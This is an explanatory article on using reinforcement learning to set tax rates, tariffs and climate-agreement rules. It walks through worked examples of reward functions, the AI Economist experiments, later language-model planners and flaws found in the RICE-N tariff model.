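# Setting taxes, tariffs, market rules and protocol parameters by reinforcement learning: what a reward function captures and what it leaves out

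## What does it mean to turn a policy decision into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that have scored well. The method became famous through programs that play Go and StarCraft. Since 2020 researchers have also applied it to decisions made by governments and other rule-making bodies, such as setting tax rates, tariffs, interest rates, market rules, and the parameters of blockchain applications, which are financial programs running on a shared public ledger.

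Unlike a game, a tax system doesn't come with a score, so somebody has to write a formula for one. This formula, called the reward function, takes what happened in the economy and returns a single number (a scalar) for the program to maximise.

### One tax rate and two workers

In a toy example, a planner, the program that plays the government, sets taxes for two simulated workers. Without tax, one worker would earn 10 coins a day and the other 40. The planner picks one tax rate for both and splits the revenue equally between them. The workers do less as the rate rises. If they keep 80% of each coin, for example, they earn 80% of what they would have earned untaxed. The effort of working offsets half the benefit of each worker's take-home pay, so a worker's well-being, which economists call utility, equals half their take-home pay plus half the tax revenue.

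Suppose the score is the well-being of the poorer worker. The planner doesn't know the arithmetic above and can only pick a rate and receive a score. It tries 0% and scores 5. When it tries 60%, earnings drop to 4 and 16 coins, the tax raises 12, each worker gets 6 back, and the score is 6.8. The planner then picks high rates more often, but still tries others from time to time. A rate of 20% scores 7.2 and a rate of 40% scores 7.8. If the planner may choose only multiples of 20%, it ends up choosing 40% nearly every time.

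Published systems are much larger, but they run the same loop. Their planners usually set several rates over many periods, so training produces a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Machine-learning papers call this rule a "policy", which is different from a public policy. Training maximises the total score over a whole run, so a tax that lowers the score at first can still be chosen if it raises the score enough later. In the more ambitious systems, the workers are also learning programs, and they adapt to the planner's taxes while the planner adapts to them. This is called two-level learning, and it is hard to keep stable because each side's best choice changes whenever the other side changes.

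### Five choices before training starts

Setting policy by reinforcement learning requires designers to choose which levers the planner controls, what it can observe, which agents the simulated economy includes and how they behave, what the reward is, and when to stop.

A lever is a quantity the planner may change. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), the best-known tax system of this type, let its planner set the marginal tax rate, meaning the tax on the next coin earned, for each income bracket. The planner could not change the bracket boundaries or the rule that returned the revenue to everyone in equal shares. In TaxAI, a simulated economy used as the case study in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), the government also sets wealth taxes, consumption taxes and spending. A planner that controls only income tax rates will never recommend a wealth tax, even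 if one would raise the score more.

Designers also withhold information from the planner. Zheng and colleagues let their planner observe trades but not each worker's skill. The TaxAI government receives economy-wide totals, while each household observes its own productivity and assets plus some group averages. Real tax offices cannot look up how much a person could earn if they tried harder, and a planner with that information would design taxes that no state could collect.

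Simulated populations differ in who they include and which members learn. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an economy of 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a planner that taxes and redistributes. The workers choose employers and purchases, the firms set prices and wages, and all of them learn. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes this design from one in which only the planner learns and the rest of the economy is a fixed model or a statistical fit to past data. The difference matters for taxes in particular, because simulated citizens who follow a fixed formula cannot discover a loophole that isn't already in the formula. People with no counterpart in the simulation, such as pensioners in an economy of workers, add nothing to the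 score.

Reinforcement learning can optimise "any scalar objective", as Curry and colleagues put it, including formulas too awkward for the calculus that economists normally use. The one firm requirement is that the simulator can compute the objective. It can easily compute equality of income, but it can compute whether citizens regard a tax as fair only if somebody first builds a model of their opinions.

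The stopping point gets the least attention. A researcher can check every option for a single tax rate, but not for dozens of interacting rates and agents. Rawat concludes that "convergence" in this literature generally means that training has stopped changing the learned rule, which doesn't prove that the rule is the best one or that the citizens have settled into a stable response. In one partial test, Curry and colleagues froze every type of agent but one and retrained that type to see how much it could still gain. They also found that once firms could export, their economy settled into several qualitatively different states, so the same reward can produce different recommendations from different starting points.

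### Adding up well-being

When the planner's aim is the good of everyone, the reward is usually a social welfare function: a formula that ranks states of a society by combining its members' fortunes into one number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the three that recur most often. Writing u₁ to uₙ for the utilities of n people, they are:

- the sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, also called the utilitarian objective;
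- the welfare of the worst off, min(u₁, …, uₙ), called egalitarian or, after the philosopher John Rawls, Rawlsian;
- the product, (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), called Nash welfare. The root rescales the number and leaves the ranking alone.

Suppose society A has two people with incomes of 10 and 50 coins, society B has two people with incomes of 20 and 28, and each coin counts, for now, as one unit of well-being. The sum ranks A higher, by 60 to 48. The worst-off rule ranks B higher, by 20 to 10. The product also ranks B higher, by 560 to 500 before taking the root, because a very low income greatly lowers the product even when the other income is high.

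The product does not always side with the worst off, though. Here is the two-worker economy again, scored all three ways:

| Tax rate | Poorer worker (the worst off) | Richer worker | Sum | Product (before the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 20.0 | **25.0** | 100 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 16.8 | 24.0 | **121** |
| 40% | **7.8** | 13.2 | 21.0 | 103 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 63 |

The resulting tax is zero when the reward is the sum, 20% when it is the product and 40% when it is the worst-off rule. The three cases have the same workers, policy lever and training, and differ only in the one line of code that defines the reward.

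The sum looks harsh here only because a coin is worth the same to both workers. Economists normally assume that an extra coin adds less to the well-being of a rich person than of a poor one, which makes the sum favour more sharing. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the sum of utilities ranks societies exactly as the product of incomes does, so it favours B instead of A. If taxes had no effect on what people earn, maximising the sum would require complete equality, a result that Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, trace to Francis Edgeworth in 1897. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how fast the value of a coin falls as income rises. Piketty and Saez point out that nobody can observe this quantity or compare it between people, and they treat the curve as a statement of how much a society values redistribution. So a designer who picks "the sum"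 has made only part of the value judgement, and the rest is in the utility formula, where a reader is less likely to look for it.

### The economics the method inherits

Economists were studying how to design rules for self-interested people decades before anyone trained a planner. According to VoxEU (2007), Leonid Hurwicz started this field, called mechanism design, in the 1960s by asking how a planner should decide when the relevant information is spread among many people. A mechanism specifies what each participant may do and how their actions together produce an outcome. In an auction, the participants submit bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and what they pay. The designer does not know what the item is worth to each bidder, and the bidders have no reason to reveal it. So the designer works out how people would behave under each candidate set of rules and picks the set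 with the best predicted result. The theory has helped economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures, according to the *Press release* for the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, which Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

An income tax is a mechanism in this sense, and James Mirrlees analysed it as one in 1971. People in his model differ only in skill, meaning the wage they can command. The government wants to move money from the highly skilled to the less skilled, but it observes only what people earn. If it taxes high earnings too heavily, skilled people work less and the government can't tell them apart from unskilled ones. The planner in Zheng and colleagues' model can't observe skill either, so it faces the same problem.

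Piketty and Saez judge that Mirrlees's paper had an enormous influence on theory but little on policy, because it yielded few general lessons. The theory became more usable around 2000, when Emmanuel Saez and others rewrote its results in terms of quantities that economists can estimate from data. The central quantity is elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners* gives an example in which work hours have an elasticity of −0.2 to the marginal tax rate, so a 10% increase in the rate cuts hours by 2%. Tax theorists more often relate earnings to the share of each coin that the worker keeps. This elasticity, written here as e, is normally positive. In the two-worker economy e is 1, since keeping 20% less means earning 20% less.

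For a single flat rate, the revenue-maximising tax is 1/(1 + e). That gives 50% for the two workers, and 80% if e were 0.25. A government that cares about more than revenue needs one further number. The formula that Piketty and Saez derive is

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e),

where g is the average weight that society puts on an extra coin for each person, with high earners counting for more in the average in proportion to their income. If everyone's coin counts equally, g is 1 and the best rate is zero, which is the answer the sum gave in the table. If only the poorer worker counts, g works out at 0.4 and the best rate is 37.5%. The search in steps of 20 points landed on 40% because that was the nearest option available.

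Someone who dislikes the formula's answer of 37.5% can dispute g, which is a matter of values, separately from e, which is a matter of fact. An earlier paper on the same tax system, *The AI Economist* (2020), calls estimating e, the elasticity, "highly non-trivial in real-world economies", and Piketty and Saez add that economists know little about long-run responses such as choices of education and career. Reinforcement learning replaces e with simulated people and g with a reward function. Researchers can then study economies too complex for the algebra, where people trade with one another and plan over many years, but they can no longer derive the answer in one line.

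### From simulation to decision

Suppose a finance ministry trains a planner that produces a tax rate of 40%. Officials might treat the system as a simulation, weighing its result alongside other evidence before making their own decision. The ministry might instead treat the 40% as a draft change that a minister or parliament must approve before it binds anyone. Or the new rate might take effect automatically. People would still have chosen the settings the planner controls, their limits and the reward in advance, but nobody would have decided on that particular change. The learned rule could be the same in all three arrangements. They differ in whether a person has to act before a bad rate applies to taxpayers, and in how much that person would need to understand to refuse it.

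Most published work is meant to inform policy decisions, though often it has not yet done so. Researchers train a planner in an artificial economy, or one fitted to historical data, and report the resulting policy. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

Delegation differs from automation in the everyday sense. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, distinguish automating a task, such as calculating a tax return, from optimising the policy itself. A tax office can automate all its billing while parliament still sets the tax rates.

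They worry mainly about what happens when optimisation succeeds. In their example, a state uses AI to tune its taxes to reduce inequality. They conclude that such a system could work as its designers intended and still push aside the political values that compete with equality. They also see a benefit, because the state would have to write down its aim, and citizens could then debate it. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that human policy-makers often serve special interests or pursue their own re-election, and suggest that an explicit objective might tie decisions more closely to what the public wants.

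Both papers accept that the aim has to become a formula. Some parts of governing are hard to write that way, and what happens to them is an open question. They include values the formula omits, procedural legitimacy (the standing a decision gets from who made it and how), and contestability (the practical ability of affected people to learn the grounds for a decision and have it changed). Critics of the method argue that it drops them. Its defenders can answer that legislators already trade people's interests off against each other, usually without stating the weights, and that a reward function at least makes the weights explicit.

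## How does a learning system set taxes, and what did the experiments find?

The AI Economist is still the reference point for learned tax policy. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, released it as a preprint in April 2020 and published a revised version in *Science Advances* in 2022. Later researchers have reused its simulated world, its scoring formulas or the taxes it used for comparison, so its details also matter for judging their results.

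### A world of wood, stone and houses

The simulated economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of squares, 25 by 25 for four workers and 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and a worker who steps onto one collects the material. A worker with one unit of each can build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill, which is fixed throughout a run. Water and other workers' houses block movement, so a worker's starting position also matters.

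Workers can also offer to buy or sell a unit of wood or stone at any whole-number price from 0 to 10 coins, and the market matches the offers. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. A worker chooses among 50 actions at each step, counting each possible trade offer as a separate action.

Occupations appear in this world during training without being programmed in. Workers with low building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled worker buys materials and builds. That worker also works and earns the most, which creates an inequality for the planner to reduce.

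A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in increments of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion possible schedules a year. The bracket boundaries are those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the top bracket begins at about 510 coins. At the end of the year the simulator collects the tax and returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares.

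### The workers' score and the planner's score

Each worker tries to maximise this utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the worker has accumulated after tax and redistribution, L is the labour the worker has done so far, and η is a positive number that sets how quickly extra money loses value. If η were 0.5, for example, 100 coins would add 18 to a worker's utility and 400 coins would add 38. The worker's reward at each step is the change in u since the previous step.

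Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two scores. One is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, in which each worker's weight is inversely proportional to the coins they hold and the weights add up to 1. If four workers hold 100, 100, 200 and 400 coins, their weights are about 36%, 36%, 18% and 9%, so a unit of utility for either of the poorest two counts four times as much as a unit for the richest. The 2022 article calls this score "utilitarian", but the 2020 preprint used the word in its ordinary sense, for a sum that counts everyone equally.

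The other score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all ordered pairs of workers) / (2N × total coins)

equality = 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)

N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one worker holds everything. A society of two workers with 10 and 50 coins has an equality of 1/3 and a score of 20. A society with 20 and 28 coins has fewer coins in total, but its equality is 5/6 and its score is 40. The formula does not include labour, so reducing the workers' effort does not in itself raise the planner's score.

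### Training two learners at once

Two-level learning is most unstable early in training. An untrained worker wanders around the grid, expends labour and rarely builds a house. If the planner is also untrained, it sets taxes at random, and some of those taxes take most of the few coins the worker earns. The worker may then learn that doing nothing is best. If it does, production collapses and the planner can no longer learn which taxes are better.

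Zheng and colleagues avoid this by introducing the difficulties in stages. For the first 50 million steps, the workers train without taxes while the penalty for labour in their reward rises gradually to its full level. They then train for another billion steps with taxes, under a cap on the marginal rate that also rises gradually. In the 2020 preprint, the cap rose from 10% to 100% over the first 54 million steps of this phase.

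They also make the planner set nearly random taxes at first, so that the workers learn to respond to a wide range of schedules. They do this through entropy regularisation, which gives a learner a bonus for unpredictable choices. The planner's bonus starts large and then shrinks, and after roughly 30 million steps the planner begins to choose rates based on their results. When the researchers shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because its score still reflected the mistakes of half-trained workers. Even with these precautions, the planner's score swung widely early in training.

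The Lucas critique is the objection that past data cannot show how people will respond to a new policy. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes it because the simulated workers adapt to every new tax, but this depends on those workers responding as people would.

### Learned taxes against the Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, a schedule adapted from the 2018 US federal rates, and a tax based on a formula that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The workers trained under each one. The Saez formula extends the flat-rate formula to give a separate marginal rate at each income z:

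t(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) × e)

G(z) is the average weight that society puts on people who earn more than z, and e is again the elasticity. The new term, a(z), roughly measures how many people earn about z relative to how many earn more. A higher marginal rate at z discourages the people who earn about z and collects money from everyone who earns more, so the best rate is lower where a(z) is high.

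The first comparison used an economy simple enough for the formula to be correct. Each of 100 workers chose once how many hours to work, and no worker's choice affected anyone else. The planner's tax rates were nearly the same as the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This was mainly a check on the training method, since economists could already solve this case.

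No such solution exists for Gather-Trade-Build, where the learned tax did better than the Saez formula. With four workers, it scored more than 8% higher on weighted utility and more than 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers on a map with the same layout, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The researchers also tested four worlds in which water separated the workers into two groups and only one group could reach wood. The learned tax scored highest in all four, though in one its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

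The 8% figure is hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every worker's utility would change the percentage without changing any behaviour or the ranking of the taxes. The 12% is easier to interpret because the underlying score is measured in coins, adjusted for equality. But the Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities rather than equality times productivity, and Zheng and colleagues kept its weights the same for both objectives, adjusting only the elasticity. Some of the 12% may therefore arise because the planner was trained on the score used in the comparison and the formula was not designed for it.

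Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data on incomes and tax rates. When the researchers did this inside the simulation, they got about 0.87, but when they tried a range of values in the formula, an elasticity of about 3 produced the highest welfare. For a flat tax, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would lower the revenue-maximising rate from 53% to 25%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade. Only the most skilled worker earns enough to pay the rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, this worker buys less wood and stone, the price of materials falls, and the two least skilled workers earn less. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes. The value of 3 is therefore better understood as a correction for this omitted effect than as a measurement of how workers respond.

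The journal article used this best-performing value for the Saez tax, which gave the planner a stronger baseline to beat. The 2020 preprint had used an elasticity estimated by regression and reported a gain of 16% on equality times productivity. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the length of training, so the better elasticity may explain only part of the fall from 16% to 12%. A government could not try a range of elasticities on its population and keep the best one, so the journal article's Saez tax is stronger than one a government could compute. The planner also had a billion steps of practice, which no government has.

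The ranking of the other taxes also depended on the objective. Zheng and colleagues report that the Saez tax always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers.

### An irregular schedule, and workers who game it

US marginal rates rise with income. The Saez rates in this world mostly fall, because the simulation has fewer very high earners than the income distributions for which the formula gives rising rates. The learned tax in the four-worker world set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the ranges on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510.

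Under this schedule, transfers from the most skilled worker to the rest were 46% larger than under the other taxes, and the less skilled workers earned 9% more from trading. Incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64% more common, while incomes above 510 became rare. Low rates just below the top bracket may have kept the skilled builder working and buying materials, but Zheng and colleagues say that these worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

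Repeated training runs with the same world and objective produced similar taxes. The median distance between their schedules, on the researchers' measure, was 0.15, compared with 0.57 for runs that differed in world, objective or both. Small changes to the world could change the taxes substantially. In the worlds divided by water, with equality times productivity as the objective, the planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins less than income below 84 when the two most skilled workers started on the side with more resources. When they started on the other side, it taxed the higher range more. The 2020 preprint reported a higher top rate than either the US or the Saez schedule, but this feature is not prominent in the 2022 results. None of these schedules can serve as general advice about which incomes to tax.

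High earners in the simulation also learned to pay less tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. Suppose a tax takes 60% of the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 20% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 coins in total, while one who earns 200 coins in one year and nothing in the next pays only 80. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, since the workers cannot hide income. It appeared under the learned tax but not under the US schedule, where rising rates penalise uneven earnings. The learned tax lost more revenue as gaming increased, but its net revenue was still the highest of all the taxes.

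The workers found this loophole without being told to look for it, which is good evidence for letting simulated citizens learn. But they can't avoid tax by emigrating, setting up a company or working for cash, so the experiments didn't test the planner's tax against those responses.

### The trial with human players

The 2020 preprint also reports an experiment with US participants, whom Zheng and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants played in groups of four, each controlling one worker in a version of the same world. Each group played four five-minute rounds, one under each tax system, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their utility in the game, and the average payment was $11.26 for about half an hour.

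The researchers had to change the game for human players. They removed trading because they found no interface for it that was usable enough, and they made building the only action that required labour. People also produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the bracket boundaries by three to keep all the brackets in use. They reused a tax schedule that had performed well in an earlier simulation rather than retraining the planner. The schedule had high rates on middle incomes, and they named it "Camelback" after its shape.

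The Camelback tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Its only statistically significant advantage on this measure was over having no tax. It significantly outperformed all three alternatives on utility weighted by inverse income, which the researchers measured in a separate batch of 60 rounds.

A tax that a planner had learned from simulated workers still did reasonably well with real people, even though they behaved differently. Some blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents did not do. But the trial provides little evidence about why the learned tax should beat the formula, because it had no trade, the main channel through which one worker's tax affected another's income. The researchers also discarded 14 of the 125 rounds because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they attributed to connection problems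 or players not taking part properly. Production is half of the first score, so this filter could also have removed rounds in which a tax discouraged people from working.

### Language models as citizens and governments

Zheng and colleagues promised to publish their code, partly because they hoped this would help democratise policymaking. Others have since built on the work. In 2025, two groups replaced some or all of the specially trained networks with large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

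In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to simulate both 100 workers and the planner that taxed them. Each worker was given a written character, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and a wage drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Workers chose how many hours to work, and the planner adjusted seven tax brackets once per tax year to maximise the sum of each worker's utility divided by income. This score is close to the first of the two used in the AI Economist.

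This system learns without changing the language model itself. The planner's next prompt includes the best earlier tax schedules and their scores, with instructions to try new rates at first and later settle on those that scored well. The planner did better with longer tax years, which gave workers time to adjust and made the effects of its choices visible. It reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with 128 steps.

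In Karten and colleagues' detailed results, tax schedules they label Saez outperformed their planner, although their abstract says the planner improves on Saez solutions. With seven brackets, the planner's tax raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets and workers who followed a standard utility formula. Both Saez schedules started from the planner's solution and improved on it. In the seven-bracket case, the researchers searched over small changes to the rates because they could not estimate a single elasticity. The results suggest that the language model found a good region and a more conventional search then found a better tax within it.

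Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In one run with three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a planner with no reward formula. Language models played 50 households, deciding each month how much to work and spend, and another language model set the taxes. The researchers gave this planner every household's income and wealth, the recent tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity, and told it to build the society it considered best. They scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity. Over 120 simulated months, the planner scored higher than the Saez tax, the US schedule and no tax, though its advantage appeared only after about month 40. The Saez tax kept inflation lower.

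Strictly speaking, TaxAgent is not reinforcement learning, because its planner has no numerical reward to maximise. This avoids the need to write down an aim, but it also loses the main benefit of a written aim, which is that citizens can read and dispute it, as they could with the AI Economist's formula. TaxAgent's criteria for a good society are implicit in the training of a commercial language model.

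Having no tax always produced the highest productivity in Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, but it produced the lowest in Wang and colleagues'. The two papers measure productivity slightly differently, and TaxAgent's economy includes consumer spending, interest and unemployment, which the AI Economist's lacks. Even so, a government using these simulators to find out whether redistribution reduces output would get a different answer from each, even before any planner had started to learn.

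### Better learners and competing governments

Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning and improved the planner. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, used the four-worker version of Gather-Trade-Build. Their planner learns a predictive model of the society and trains partly on runs generated by that model, so it needs fewer runs in the original simulator. It also infers each worker's hidden traits, such as skill, from the worker's past behavior.

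That inference matters for the problem Mirrlees analysed, because a planner that can infer skill from past behaviour is less restricted than a government that sees only income. In the experiment, the new planner achieved more equality than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with about the same productivity. The researchers did not compare it with the Saez tax or with any real tax schedule.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, dropped the assumption that there is only one government. Each government in their simulation taxes income, assets and capital, and decides how much to spend. Capital moves away from governments whose capital tax is above the average and towards those below it. Training again proceeds in stages, with capital hardly able to move at first and becoming more mobile as the governments learn.

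Each government's reward is the logarithm of output multiplied by one minus the Gini index. With two governments, the new method produced 4.1% more output than a simpler algorithm, and its Gini index for income was 5% lower, but households consumed 4.8% less. With five governments, the new method had the lowest inequality and the highest consumption of the four algorithms tested, but the lowest output.

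The reward formula helps explain that last result. With five governments, output averaged 5.21 million under the new method and 5.64 million under the most productive alternative, a difference of almost 8%. The difference between the logarithms of these figures is only about 0.5%. Income inequality on the Gini index was 29.4% under the new method, compared with 36.7% under the alternative, which raises the equality part of the score by about 12%. Guo and colleagues say they use the logarithm for numerical stability, but it also makes each government's reward much less sensitive to output than to equality.

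These five systems differ so much in design that their headline gains cannot go on one scale:

| System | Who plays the workers | Planner's aim | What it was up against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 or 10 trained agents | Weighted utility, or equality × productivity | Saez tax, US rates, no tax | Beat the Saez tax by 2% to 12% in the open world |
| Karten and colleagues | 100 language-model workers | Utility divided by income | Saez-type schedules, US rates | Beat US rates, lost to the Saez-type schedules |
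| Wang and colleagues | 50 language-model households | The society the model considers best | Saez tax, US rates, no tax | Led on equality × productivity after about month 40 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | 4 trained agents | Balance of equality and productivity | Other learning algorithms | More equality, with productivity similar to PPO |
| Guo and colleagues | Trained households under several governments | Log output × (1 − Gini) | Other learning algorithms | Less inequality, mixed results on output and consumption |

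The last two comparisons only test one way of training a planner against another, so they don't show whether a learned tax beats one that a government could adopt without machine learning. Comparisons with the Saez tax give stronger evidence on that question, and their results depend on how much the Saez formula leaves out. In the one-step economy, where the formula's assumptions held, the planner only matched it. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, conventional search improved on the planner's schedule. The planner had its clearest advantage in Gather-Trade-Build, where workers trade and can shift income between years. Rawat reports a similar pattern across economic problems, with exact methods usually matching or beating reinforcement learning where they are feasible. The case for learning is therefore strongest where economists cannot compute the answer another way, which is also where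 it is hardest to check whether the planner has found the best tax.

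## How has the method been used for tariffs and interest rates?

A tariff is a tax on imports. It works partly through its effect on other governments, which may change their behaviour to avoid it or retaliate with their own tariffs. A simulator for tariffs therefore needs several governments that learn at the same time, each with its own reward.

Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) built a simulator of this kind, RICE-N, for a competition called AI for Global Climate Cooperation, and described it in a paper of the same name. It has 27 fictitious regions, with populations, economies and emissions fitted to World Bank data. Cutting emissions costs the region that does it but benefits all of them, so each region does better if the others make the cuts. Entrants had to design negotiation rules that would get self-interested regions to cut emissions anyway.

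A run covers about a century in five-year steps. At each step the regions first negotiate under rules the entrant has written. Each region then chooses how much of its output to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to order from every other region, the most it will export, and what tariff to put on each trading partner's goods.

Several of the suggested rules use tariffs as sanctions. Under the simplest, a region that cuts emissions more than its partner taxes that partner's goods in proportion to the gap. In a climate club, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, members commit to a minimum emissions cut and put a minimum tariff on non-members' goods. If the tariff is high enough, joining costs less than staying out.

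### What a region is rewarded for

Each region's reward depends on consumption per person:

r = P × (C/P)^(1−η) / (1−η)

P is the region's population, C is its total consumption, and η again sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. The region maximises the discounted sum of r over the whole run. Total consumption combines home-produced and imported goods in a formula that rewards variety, and a tariff can enter it in only two places:

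imports consumed = imports received × (1 − own tariff)

home goods consumed = (1 − savings rate) × output − exports

Suppose region A orders 10 units from region B and B ships them. Without a tariff, A consumes 10 units and B has 10 fewer to consume at home. If A imposes a tariff of 50%, A consumes 5 units and the other 5 go into a reserve fund. B still ships 10 units, so its consumption is the same as without the tariff. Prices in the simulator are fixed, so the tariff doesn't force B to lower its prices either.

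Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), a competing team, noticed the problem. In *AI4GCC*, they took regions that had trained without negotiation for 100,000 runs and picked one at random as the subject of each test. The subject faced a fixed tariff from every other region as a "pariah", the tariffs the others had learned to set as a control, and no tariffs as a free trader. The team tried three levels of fixed tariff, up to the simulator's maximum, and ran each condition 1,000 times. They scaled rewards separately for each region because rich and poor regions score very differently.

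The pariahs did no worse than the controls or the free traders. The team confirmed that the tariffs had been applied, but the regions might have been trading too little for a tariff to matter. To test this, the team fixed imports and exports at high levels and compared maximum tariffs with none. The tariffs still did not change the target's reward, but the region that imposed them lost between 0.02% and 6.5% of its own reward.

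Refusing to buy from an offender backfired as a punishment. When Renting and colleagues stopped all trade, every region's reward rose, by between 1% and 2,322%. The consumption formula values a region's own goods so highly that imports don't make up for the goods it exports.

### What the flaw does to conclusions about sanctions

In this version of RICE-N, a tariff costs the exporting region nothing, so regions would correctly learn that they need not join a climate club to escape it. A researcher who saw none join might wrongly conclude that trade sanctions don't work, even though real exporters facing a tariff lose sales or have to cut their prices. More training would only teach the regions more reliably that imposing a tariff wastes their own consumption.

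A successful result would be just as hard to interpret. Zhang, Williams and colleagues reported that global temperature rose less when pairs of regions could negotiate emission cuts. In that protocol, the simulator holds each region to the highest cut in any proposal it has been party to by removing lower cuts from its options. When 27 regions make and answer proposals more or less at random, at least one accepted proposal will usually call for a large cut. Renting and colleagues found that the protocol did better after a single training run than after extensive training. They concluded that any apparent skill at negotiation probably came from chance, the removal of lower cuts, or both.

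The team also used the quirk themselves, submitting three practically untrained protocols to a competition track that ranked entries on temperature and world output. They admitted that this was against the spirit of the contest. Tariffs could hardly have helped an entry in that track. When the team tried 100,000 combinations of fixed choices, they got only 100 distinct pairs of scores, which depended entirely on savings and emission cuts.

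They propose fixing this by subtracting the taxed-away goods from the exporter's consumption, so that B would lose another 5 units in the example above. Regions would then have a reason to avoid facing tariffs, but the modeller would be choosing how much a tariff hurts. Earlier climate models made this choice explicitly, by setting a fixed loss of welfare per unit of tariff. Any finding about how high a tariff must be to change a country's behaviour depends heavily on that choice.

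### Later work on climate agreements

Two of the critics, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, later joined the RICE-N project and co-wrote a conference paper with Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), also called *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*. It compared paired negotiation with a "Basic Club" that uses border tariffs. Both reduced warming with a small drop in production, and both spread the cost of emission cuts more evenly than no negotiation did. Rawat describes the club as self-sustaining in the set-ups tested. That can count as evidence for sanctions only if a tariff lowers the reward of the region that faces it, so the trade formula is the first thing to check. Rawat also reports the project's warning that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless money or technology flows back to them.

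Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, dropped tariffs and wrote the punishment straight into the reward. Four identical countries make each other promises about methane cuts, and a country that breaks an accepted promise loses a fixed amount. Here are the results at medium climate damage, as ranges over three training runs:

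| Penalty for breaking a promise | Total cost to the four countries | Peak warming (°C) | Average promised cut, by country (1 = maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | 1.54–1.56 | – |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.11–0.68 |
| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 1.47 | 0.19–0.83 |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 1.47–1.48 | 0–0.32 |

Countries broke some promises under the low penalty and none under the medium one. Under the high penalty they avoided ambitious promises, which Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. Peak warming hardly changed, even though the countries promised less. Imposing the penalty costs nobody anything, whereas a tariff makes the imposing country's own consumers pay more. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and note that the Paris Agreement relies on reputation and reciprocity rather than central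 sanctions.

Neither of these later projects trains a government to set tariffs for the ordinary purposes of trade policy, such as protecting an industry or raising revenue. The original RICE-N simulator could not have supported such training. Each region produces a single kind of good, so no industry can shrink while another grows. The simulator uses one number for both a region's population and its workforce, so nobody can lose a job. It calculates tariff revenue but never uses it. A real steel tariff might save jobs at steelworks and destroy them at car factories, but a reward based on average consumption would reflect only the net effect on consumption.

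### The central bank's loss

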